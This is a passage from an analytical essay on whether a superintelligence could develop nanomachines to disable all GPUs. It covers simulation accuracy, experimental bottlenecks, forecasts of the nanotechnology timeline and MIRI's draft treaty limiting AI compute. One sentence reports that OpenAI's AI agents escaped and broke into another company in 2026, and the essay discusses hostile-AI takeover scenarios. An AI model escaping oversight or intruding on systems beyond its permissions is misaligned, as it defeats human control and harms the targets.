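Part of the investigation is now out of date. In 2023, titotal described the field as "fairly dead" and wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. CBN Nano has since done it hundreds of times on silicon, so titotal underestimated what people could achieve without a superintelligence. Moriarty's broader judgement has held up better. He said that the world was very far from Yudkowsky's scenario and that nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

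### Simulation in place of experiments

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could calculate their results. The equation that governs electrons in molecules, the Schrödinger equation, has been known since 1926, but exact solutions are out of reach for all but the smallest systems because every electron affects every other. Suppose a computer divides space into 10 points in each direction. To describe N electrons together, it must store about

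10^(3N)

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, keeps track of the overall density of electrons and estimates the effect they have on one another. In its simpler forms the cost grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, while the cost of one more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If a supercomputer took one minute to handle 100 electrons by the cheap method and 100 minutes by the better one, larger systems would take this long:

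| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A planetary gear that Drexler designed has about 3,500 atoms, which would put it near the bottom row. But engineers could use quantum calculations for only the few atoms that react, and mechanical models, which take much less computation, for the rest. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler says that existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind.

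The reacting atoms are where small errors matter most. The rate of a reaction driven by heat depends on exp(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy barrier. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a mistake of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

exp(0.1 ÷ 0.026) ≈ 47.

Common approximations are often wrong by at least that much. A reader of titotal's work who runs a molecular nanotechnology company said that current programs are far too imprecise to plan reliable diamondoid mechanosynthesis, even when a calculation takes weeks.

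Simulations of proposed tools have disagreed with each other and with experiments. According to titotal, an early simulation of a germanium-based tool for placing carbon on diamond found that it would fail four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that it would work every time, which titotal thought unlikely. CBN Nano's calculations for its own tool disagreed with its experiments on silicon. The two bond strengths it compared differed by only 0.061 electronvolts, which is probably too little for such a calculation to determine which bond is stronger.

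### Learned models of chemistry

Machine learning has sped up some of these calculations much more than the "somewhat" that titotal expected in 2023. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations, which took about six billion hours of processor time. Neural networks that learn from such data can estimate the energies and forces in a molecule roughly 10,000 times faster than density functional calculations can. At that rate, the 1.9 years in the bottom row of the table would become about 100 minutes.

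A neural network trained on approximate calculations also learns their errors. In 2025, Microsoft researchers instead trained a network on more accurate calculations for small molecules and used it to replace the least certain part of density functional theory. The typical error in the energy needed to separate a small molecule into atoms fell to about 0.05 electronvolts. If the method were equally accurate for energy barriers, the reaction rates it predicts would typically be off by a factor of about seven at room temperature, instead of nearly 50.

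These results weaken the argument that simulation must stay too slow. They do less to resolve doubts about accuracy in the cases that matter most for mechanosynthesis, where bonds are half broken and atoms are in strained positions that are rare in the training data. An AI could run more of the compute-intensive calculations to cover those cases, and a superintelligence might find better approximations than people have. Nobody knows how much better, because an accurate shortcut may not exist for every problem.

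Even a perfect calculation would describe only the structure entered into the computer. A real surface may have a missing atom or a stray hydrogen. An AI would have to inspect the surface to find such faults, or design a process that works despite them.

### How much experiments would slow an AI

The usual comparison is with games. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, titotal notes, but people in a laboratory have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out why the last experiment failed, perhaps because a colleague contaminated the samples. An AI that relied on human staff would have to work at their pace. Replacing them with robots would first require an automated laboratory, which titotal expects would take more than a few years to build.

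Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. Their page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. Similarly, if a research project would take people 30 years, including six years of waiting for experiments, an AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the other 24 years of work in about 21 hours but would still have to wait six years for the experiments.

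Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking would also shorten the waiting. An AI could find the answer to a question in old data, replace a slow test with a fast one, or run many crude tests at once and untangle the results. It could also build a device that would work whichever of several theories was true. They point out that careful thinkers did not need to wait for astronomers to confirm general relativity during the 1919 eclipse, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

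Physics is a favourable example, because a few simple laws cover a huge range of cases. The other example, the Human Genome Project, is closer to nanotechnology. It finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment. This shows that people can work on a bottleneck once they notice it, but the project still took 13 years.

Running tests in parallel helps least when each stage needs tools from the stage before. In a hypothetical case, six generations of machinery might each take ten rounds of building and testing. The whole sequence would last 60 weeks if a round took a week, but 15 years if it took three months, however fast the AI thought between rounds. The length of a round may therefore matter more than the intelligence of the designer, although a superintelligence might need only two rounds per generation or might skip some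 generations entirely.

Automated laboratories have started to shorten the rounds of experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. This took more than 36,000 reactions, so the AI's success relied on extensive testing. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and might need fewer reactions.

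Moriarty suggested that machine learning could classify microscope images, improve the probe's tip and position atoms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's system for manipulating single molecules is a step in that direction. If automation reduced a carbon transfer from ten minutes to ten seconds, one microscope could make the 10-nanometre ball of diamond in about five days instead of more than ten months. That would help the research greatly, but a single device in Drexler's nanofactory would still be ten million times faster than the microscope.

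### Whether a computer can check chemistry as it checks proofs

AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is evidence that AI can do original work on hard problems, which is relevant to molecular design. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. An AI can try a million bad ideas and keep the one that passes, without running any physical experiments.

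Go has the same advantage because its rules determine exactly who has won. This allowed AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Yudkowsky cites, to learn the game without human examples. It surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

A computer can't fully verify a result in chemistry. A program can check whether a design obeys the rules of bonding or whether a simulation solved its equations correctly, and a mathematician could prove something about an idealised molecule. But none of this guarantees that the approximations are good enough or that the real sample matches the model. The final check has to be a measurement, and measurements can mislead too. In 2023, researchers reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly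 because the software had misread the X-ray patterns.

Protein designs come closest to being quick and reliable to test. A laboratory can order the DNA for a design, make the protein and test whether it binds its target within a few weeks. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested no more than 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. For half the targets, at least one antibody worked. Earlier methods often needed thousands of candidates. The same year, David Baker's laboratory published enzymes it had designed from scratch. Their measured structures matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres, but the measurements were made in crystals, where proteins move much less than they do in water.

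AI will therefore probably speed up the start of the soft path more than the rest of it. Protein designers have large databases, good predictive models and cheap tests. They have little data and no cheap test for the stiff machinery that would have to follow. On the hard path, researchers still have to check each step with a microscope. An AI might use protein machines to make later tests cheaper, but someone would first have to build those machines.

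### Is human research a fair guide?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, replied that titotal's investigation had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could produce atomically precise manufacturing in a few years. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce it within our lifetimes.

Both were at least 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than natural life was possible, if it could be made of any material. Both also thought that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build it in a million years. Kokotajlo then reasoned that nobody knows how much more research is required, so people should spread their guesses over many orders of magnitude. If the answer is equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude, and AI could cover five of them, the chance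 of success is 50 percent. Kokotajlo's own guess was also about 50 percent, though he admitted he had made the number up.

The weakness of this method is that its answer depends on the range chosen. If the range covered 20 orders of magnitude instead of ten, the chance would be 25 percent. titotal also objected that a galaxy has resources the Earth lacks, and that an AI working in secret would be short of computers and laboratories. Kokotajlo had not assumed secrecy. He imagined AIs with a nation of people to do physical work for them, and thought they could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal doubted that a nation could keep such a project secret.

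The GPU scenario falls between these two cases. The AI's developers would help it, but they would have to hide their purpose from rivals and governments, who would try to stop them. A laboratory on the scale Kokotajlo describes would be hard to hide.

In November 2023, Yudkowsky broadly endorsed a reader's remark that stiffness is the main advantage of diamondoid parts. He said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble diamond mechanically. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are strong, but titotal answered that existing bacteria are full of them, so the new name did not distinguish the proposed machines from ordinary life. Strong bonds can also hinder assembly, as superglue on a bricklayer's gloves would hinder bricklaying.

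### Does refuting one example weaken the general claim?

Many readers thought titotal had attacked only an example of Yudkowsky's general claim, which is that a superintelligence would find some overwhelming technology and could find another if diamondoid machines proved impossible. One reader disagreed, comparing Yudkowsky to someone who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. The reader argued that if an engineer shows the boilers are safe and the person then says a sandbar will sink the ship instead, listeners should become at least slightly less confident that it will sink. Another reader replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that blowing up the boilers was only one way a saboteur might sink the ship.

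Both can be right, because the size of the change depends on how likely the example was to work if the general claim was true. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in the general claim and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 50 percent chance that this particular method works. If the claim is false, the method fails. Learning that the method fails should then reduce their confidence to

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 82 percent.

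If they had given the method just a 5 percent chance, their confidence would fall only to 89.5 percent. Yudkowsky presented nanotechnology as a lower bound backed by detailed analysis, which suggests he thought it very likely to work. A real refutation should therefore lower his confidence more than his defenders allow. But titotal acknowledged not providing one. The investigation shows that the method is difficult and that people have made little progress. This is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do than a refutation would be.

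Substituting another technology for nanotechnology helps the general claim more than it helps the GPU scenario, because a hostile AI could use any weapon that worked, while the GPU scenario requires one that spares people and other equipment.

### Drexler's view and the missing estimate

Drexler is more optimistic about nanotechnology than titotal but considers it less important than Yudkowsky does. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that the physical principles are straightforward but that development must still go through protein engineering and several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage and AI to determine the pace. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to titotal, who expects experiments to be the bottleneck.

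But Drexler also writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He thinks AI-driven progress in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects even without nanofactories, so policy discussions can mostly leave nanotechnology out. Snodin, who was sympathetic to titotal's conclusions, expected nanotechnology to come relatively late in a world where AI accelerated everything, though perhaps still within a short time.

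If they are right, the order of events in the GPU scenario is doubtful, as well as the speed. An AI able to develop the machines would probably have changed the world in other ways first, and its owner would have less reason to wait for nanotechnology before trying to stop rivals. Those rivals might also have powerful AI by then. Yudkowsky's scenario is most plausible if one AI gets far ahead and can use that lead to build nanomachines within months.

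The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which quotes her, argues that almost nobody has tried to work out whether this is realistic. Such forecasts assume that automating AI research would produce vastly better AI, and that enough of this AI could then build almost anything quickly. Epoch AI finds the first assumption plausible, though *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The second assumption has received much less study.

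Epoch AI suggests choosing a technology, stating assumptions about the number of AI workers, their thinking speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long the job would take. For nanotechnology, that would mean listing the stages of development, the experiments each stage needs and the shortest time each experiment could take. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that combined engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, and it was about solar power.

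## Forecasts of when the capability could exist

The published forecasts cover nanofactories, molecular assemblers or proof that such things can work, not machines that could disable the world's GPUs. In 2022 Ben Snodin, who explained his reasoning more fully than most forecasters, estimated a 4 to 5 percent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Most of that chance depended on transformative AI arriving first. Someone who now thinks transformative AI is very likely by 2040 would get about 16 percent from the same method. The chance of machines that could disable all GPUs would be lower, because they would have to do much more.

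### How earlier forecasts turned out

Advocates of nanotechnology have usually expected it too soon. Drexler's 1986 range of ten to fifty years runs until 2036, so it could still prove right. He gave a more specific estimate in June 1992, when Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing how far away the technology was. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler replied that 15 years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications", or about 2007. He also told Gore that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how quickly a research programme would overcome a series of obstacles. The calculations in *Nanosystems* likewise describe a finished machine but give no date for it.

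A year later, according to Elon University's archive of old predictions, Drexler told *Wired* that he expected devices of molecular size by around 2015, with a million of 1993's supercomputers fitting in a pocket. A good smartphone in 2015 was about as fast as a handful of the best supercomputers of 1993.

Some forecasts are hard to score because they came with conditions. Gore had asked Drexler to suppose that nanotechnology would get the support biotechnology had received, which never happened. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy, in interviews for its 2015 review, that APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone all expected it to take longer. The decade has passed, but researchers never agreed on how to develop APM, so Drexler and Phoenix can say that their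 forecast wasn't tested.

Jones estimated in 2014 that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. The project behind CBN Nano is a partial test of funding on that scale. It had a budget of C$220 million, or roughly US$165 million at the time, and its largest published carbon pattern has 18 atoms. Drexler and Jones both preferred the soft path, so they might say the money went to the wrong approach. Even so, the result fits Jones's view that progress has been slow mainly because the science is difficult. Drexler attributed more of the delay to disagreement over whether APM is feasible and how to reach it.

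Other forecasts had no such conditions. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. The decade has three years left, and no such tools exist. The Nanofactory Collaboration needed parallel assembly to sell nanofactories by 2030, but it missed its 2023 target for that step, and CBN Nano still uses one tool at a time.

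According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, Yudkowsky in 1999 expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and thought nanotechnology had at least a 70 percent chance of causing human extinction. He wanted people to build a safe AI as quickly as possible to prevent such a catastrophe. In the GPU example, nanotechnology would instead be used to stop AI. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

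Sceptics have made mistakes too, such as titotal's premature verdict on placing carbon pairs, but that error was small compared with expecting major applications by 2007. The record is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts' early dates, at least for research that people do without much help from AI.

### What people expect now

Forecasts whose dates haven't passed differ by centuries. In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something like advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away, or between 2113 and 2313. In 2023, titotal guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the existing pace of research, if it happened at all. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* gives much earlier dates, but only for "early limited lab prototypes". It suggests that a major effort on many paths at once might produce them in a decade. It describes such an effort as unlikely, so it gives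 2030 or even 2040 as a better estimate.

The prediction site Manifold also gives an early date. People there bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In February 2026, the price on *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* implied a 53 percent chance, up from 47 percent the previous July. The February figure is more than ten times Snodin's figure for 2040.

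Most of the difference probably comes from the rules of the bet. The assembler must copy itself within 72 hours, with no more than 1 percent of the copy differing from the original. Nearly all its working parts must be between 1 and 100 nanometres. It needs at least 1,000 atoms other than hydrogen, about as many as in a protein of 130 amino acids. It doesn't have to make anything except a copy of itself, and it can do that in a laboratory with ingredients that people supply. Its parts may resemble enzymes, so an artificial cell might qualify. One user asked why existing experiments with RNA didn't count. Only about 36 people had traded, so one person could easily move the price.

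Metaculus, another forecasting site, combines its users' estimates without betting. In December 2024, 19 forecasters on its question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* gave a 24 percent chance by 2030, 56 percent by 2040 and 77 percent by 2050. Proof that a technology is feasible can come long before the technology itself, as it did with nuclear fusion power. The median forecast on another Metaculus question, *When will the first medical treatment based on nanorobots happen?* (2023), was June 2034. However, researchers already use the word "nanorobot" for folded DNA that carries a drug to tumours in mice, and a treatment of that kind would be little evidence about nanofactories.

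Another Manifold question suggests that some traders have only a loose idea of what they are betting on. In December 2025, traders on *How will the first artificial molecular assembler be constructed?* gave a total of 26 percent to two kinds of photolithography and to vapour deposition, which are ordinary chipmaking methods that cannot put a chosen atom in a chosen place. They gave 45 percent to protein and DNA methods and 6 percent to scanning probes, though the figure for scanning probes might be higher now because CBN Nano has since reported adding carbon.

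The sceptical Metaculus essay *When will we see real nanotechnology?* argues that no serious researcher is pursuing machines with every part in an exact position and that such machines may be fundamentally impossible. It predicts slow progress on any kind of nanosystem until there is a realistic roadmap to something society wants. The essay treats Smalley's objections about fingers as unresolved, a position that CBN Nano's experiments have made hard to maintain. Its point about demand is stronger, and Snodin also thought that the first few steps towards APM would have few commercial uses, even if later ones had many.

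### How Snodin reached his estimate

Snodin's forecast is for "advanced nanotechnology", meaning any technology based on nanoscale machinery that can manufacture at least roughly as well as consequential APM. This includes designs that rely less on stiff parts than Drexler's do. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 20 to 70 percent chance of being feasible at all, compared with 5 to 25 percent for consequential APM alone.

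If APM is feasible, his median date is about 2110. He gave a median only on that condition because a technology with less than a 50 percent chance of ever being possible has no year by which it is 50 percent likely to exist. He guessed that researchers had come about 10 percent of the way to APM in the previous 35 years. At that speed, the other 90 percent would take 315 years, until about 2337, so a median of 2110 assumes that progress will become much faster.

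For 2040, Snodin considered two cases. He gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by then without transformative AI coming first. For the case in which AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40 percent chance that someone develops it between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040, if the first two conditions hold

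The result is

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. Adding the two cases gives 4 to 5 percent. Snodin warned that he had largely made the numbers up and that they could easily change.

The sceptic who discussed the forecast with Snodin thought even a 1 percent chance without transformative AI was astonishingly high, and put it below 1 in 10,000. The sceptic argued that researchers would need several breakthroughs in a row, in about the time it takes to train three generations of graduate students, with no profit or arms race to drive them. Snodin agreed that the world was not on course for advanced nanotechnology within 20 years, but saw a small chance that it would prove much easier than it looks, since few people had really tried.

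### Updating the formula

The 16 percent chance of transformative AI now looks far too low. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. That is still six years before Snodin's deadline, and superintelligence is a higher standard than transformative AI. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so there is little reason to choose a later date.

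For someone who now puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 80 percent, and leaves the other guesses alone, the formula gives

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16 percent. The table shows how the answer changes across Snodin's own range for feasibility, with the third factor still at 40 percent.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 20% feasible | 50% feasible | 70% feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
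| 16% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 16% | 22% |

The 1 to 2 percent chance of nanotechnology without transformative AI also has to shrink, because the chance that such AI does not arrive by 2040 falls from 84 percent in Snodin's original numbers to 20 percent in the new ones. If nanotechnology is no more likely than before in a world without such AI, that scenario contributes between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The total stays close to 16 percent.

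AI forecasts cannot raise the estimate much through the first factor, because the formula would give only 20 percent even if transformative AI were certain by 2040. The estimate now depends mainly on the other two factors, which people know much less about.

CBN Nano's experiments should slightly raise the estimated chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, but they do little to resolve Snodin's doubts. He thought there might be no suitable arrangement of atoms for some of the necessary parts, or that the machinery might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain. Suppose results like CBN Nano's are 1.5 times as likely if advanced nanotechnology is feasible as they are if it isn't. Even odds would then become 1.5 to 1, which raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent.

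The third factor depends partly on the first. Evidence that transformative AI is likely by 2040 is usually also evidence that it will come sooner, leaving more time for nanotechnology. To see how much this could matter, suppose Snodin's 40 percent allowed five years for the work, with an equal chance of success each year. With ten years, the chance would be

1 − 0.6² = 0.64,

or 64 percent. Together with 60 percent for feasibility, this would bring the whole estimate to about 31 percent.

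CBN Nano's work gives reasons both to raise and to lower the third factor. An AI starting today would have a working tool and a published method, which it would not have had in 2022. But the company's calculations disagreed with its own measurements, and its microscope probably takes minutes per operation. Both problems suggest that an AI would need many slow experiments. If that cut the third factor to 20 percent and feasibility stayed at 50 percent, the answer would be 8 percent.

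One prediction market addresses the third factor almost directly. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* gave about a 60 percent chance that the first Drexler-style assembler would follow within a year of superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance that it would take more than two years. These numbers are hard to trust. The market had about ten traders, who put 51 percent on the second half of the first year and only 1.5 percent on the three months before it. They also put just 1.5 percent on an option that covers the assembler being physically impossible, which Snodin considered at least 30 percent likely.

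### From nanotechnology to disabling GPUs

All these dates are for a manufacturing technology. To estimate the chance of being able to disable the world's GPUs by 2040, a forecaster would have to multiply the chance of advanced nanotechnology by three more:

- the chance that someone could also make machines that work in the open air, if advanced nanotechnology exists
- the chance that those machines could find and disable nearly every GPU without doing unacceptable harm
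- the chance that they could go on preventing people from building more, if they could do all that

Nobody has good grounds for estimating the probabilities of the further steps between advanced nanotechnology and disabling the world's GPUs. Each step could fail, so someone who accepts 16 percent for advanced nanotechnology should give a lower figure for disabling GPUs that way. The machines that disable the GPUs would also have to be ready by 2040, so a nanofactory that first worked in 2039 would probably be too late.

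The extra factors are not independent. An AI clever enough to develop nanofactories in a few years might also solve some of the problems of working outdoors, which is a reason to expect higher values than today's engineers would give. But it doesn't help with gaps in the laws of physics or with the difficulty of testing machines safely in the whole of the outside world. Someone might also make GPU-disabling machines from engineered microbes without building a nanofactory, a route that Snodin's formula does not cover.

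The order of events may matter more than the date, because Yudkowsky's scenario requires nanotechnology to be ready before rival developers catch up with the first powerful AI. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, discuss the likely order in its January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They expect AI to direct human workers first, then machines that can build more machines without human help, with atomically precise manufacturing coming last. If they are right, nanotechnology could arrive before 2040 and still be too late for the GPU scenario, because several developers might have powerful AI and large robotic industries by then.

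### Whether there would be warning

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 review thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. Snodin also expected many years of visible work, with companies and universities competing much as they do in AI. He thought informed people would probably notice even a secret programme, for example because the relevant academics suddenly stopped publishing.

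CBN Nano is a useful test of this optimism. The Canadian government announced its funding in 2019, and in 2022 Snodin listed the project as one of the few aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology. Yet in 2023 titotal, after consulting Moriarty, called the field fairly dead, and a reader then pointed out that at least two private companies were working on it. The signs were public, but hardly anyone was looking for them. In 2022, Snodin knew of nobody else in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on extreme risks, who spent a significant part of their time on the subject.

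Shvydun and colleagues recommend watching intermediate technologies such as DNA origami instead of starting from the most extreme possibilities. They consider scaling up a huge barrier, because every added part can go wrong. The milestones below would show real progress towards a nanofactory or, in the last row, towards free-living machines.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second laboratory repeats CBN Nano's carbon placement | No report of it |
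| A probe builds a solid, three-dimensional object from carbon | Small patterns and short chains on silicon |
| A machine completes thousands of steps and repairs its own mistakes | About a 70 percent chance of finishing four steps |
| Many molecular tools work at the same time | One tool at a time |
| A DNA or protein machine can put a block at any of thousands of sites | A handful of choices |
| An artificial molecular machine makes working parts for another like itself | Not yet |
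| An artificial machine copies itself outdoors from materials it finds | Not yet |

The fourth and sixth milestones would probably matter most for timing. Better accuracy lets one microscope build a slightly larger object, but only parallel work or self-copying could close the enormous gap in output. The Manifold questions *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* and *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* concern core APM, Snodin's least demanding version. A "yes" to either would be notable, but the machinery could still be slow, expensive and able to make only one product.

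Funding and staffing are also useful indicators. Snodin guessed in 2022 that the world spent $10 million to $100 million a year on work fairly well targeted at advanced nanotechnology. A rise to several billion dollars a year would be hard to hide, and it would make the slow progress so far a poor guide to future progress.

AI-driven research could remove much of the warning time. Snodin expected a long, visible build-up, but listed AI-driven research and unexpectedly easy progress with scanning probes among the main ways he could be wrong. If an AI could do decades of research in a year, it might pass several of the milestones before anyone published a paper about the first. Observers would then have to look for the equipment the AI would need, such as large automated chemistry laboratories and unusual orders for microscopes or custom molecules. Those signs would be ambiguous, because a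 company developing drugs or new materials might buy many of the same things.

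## Treaties, sabotage and other ways of halting AI computing

Governments would not need nanotechnology to halt large-scale AI training. A few companies make the chips, and most of the chips are in large buildings that inspectors could visit. But at least the United States and China would have to decide to stop, and they have not. Most alternatives to disabling GPUs with nanotechnology are ways to get states to make that decision or to force it on a state that refuses.

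### The agreement MIRI drafted

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence for decades if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares now campaign for a treaty of this kind, and their book's website has a version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

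The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Runs of fewer than 10^22 operations would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and be monitored by inspectors. Larger runs would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. The upper limit is very low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.

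People could go on using the models they already have, and the chips would survive. But anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier example, a cluster of 16 would reach the upper limit in

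10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. An owner who stayed below the cluster limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, at which point they would be policing home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking on researchers would still be harder than checking chips, because a researcher can work on a new algorithm with very little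 equipment.

### Whether inspectors could find hidden chips

The low training limit makes cheating cheap. A cluster of about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days. It would cost roughly $9 million at 2025 prices and use about as much electricity as 250 American homes, which would hardly stand out. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, smugglers took an estimated 140,000 high-performance GPUs into China in 2024. If those were all as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for about 480 such clusters.

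But a developer who broke the limit would not necessarily have a dangerous model. Surpassing the models of 2026 with known methods would probably take thousands of chips, and a site that size is harder to hide. The gap between the legal limit and the best existing models would provide a safety margin only as long as the research restrictions held.

Some plans would monitor only new chips, since these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other's declarations.

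Leaving the chips in existence also means that a country that abandoned the agreement would have its hardware ready, whereas if the coalition had dismantled all the chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they think a deal that preserves today's AI is easier to reach. According to MIRI's summary of the rules, a country would have to give a year's notice before leaving and let the others make sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Destroying all GPUs, if that were possible, would protect better against a country leaving.

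### Enforcement and political will

Members of the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, the draft would allow narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence. The attackers would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped.

This might work against a small country, but the most likely violators are the United States and China, which are also the two main enforcers. They would at first be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself. Each would then have to rely on its own power to restrain the other.

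The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a large nuclear war. By that standard, an AI treaty with four such failures would be a disaster.

A government that tracks chips and questions researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues concede this but consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people at a private company in control of a superintelligence. That argument would be much harder to make for a developer that destroyed everyone else's GPUs.

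The most common objection is that governments will not agree. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, but it has grown since then, especially after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped and broke into another company in the summer of 2026. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence that September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint that month. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement*, a response from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, but asked for practical solutions.

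Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, still think a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they predict that the American and Chinese presidents will instead make an emergency deal after an AI disaster kills many people. They add that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

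MIRI also thinks a crisis or near miss might prompt rapid action, so the disagreement is mostly about the form of the deal. It suggests that the two governments start by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then give advance notice of major training runs. Even if the Harrises are right about the Senate, these early steps would give the governments some practice at checking each other before an emergency.

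### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

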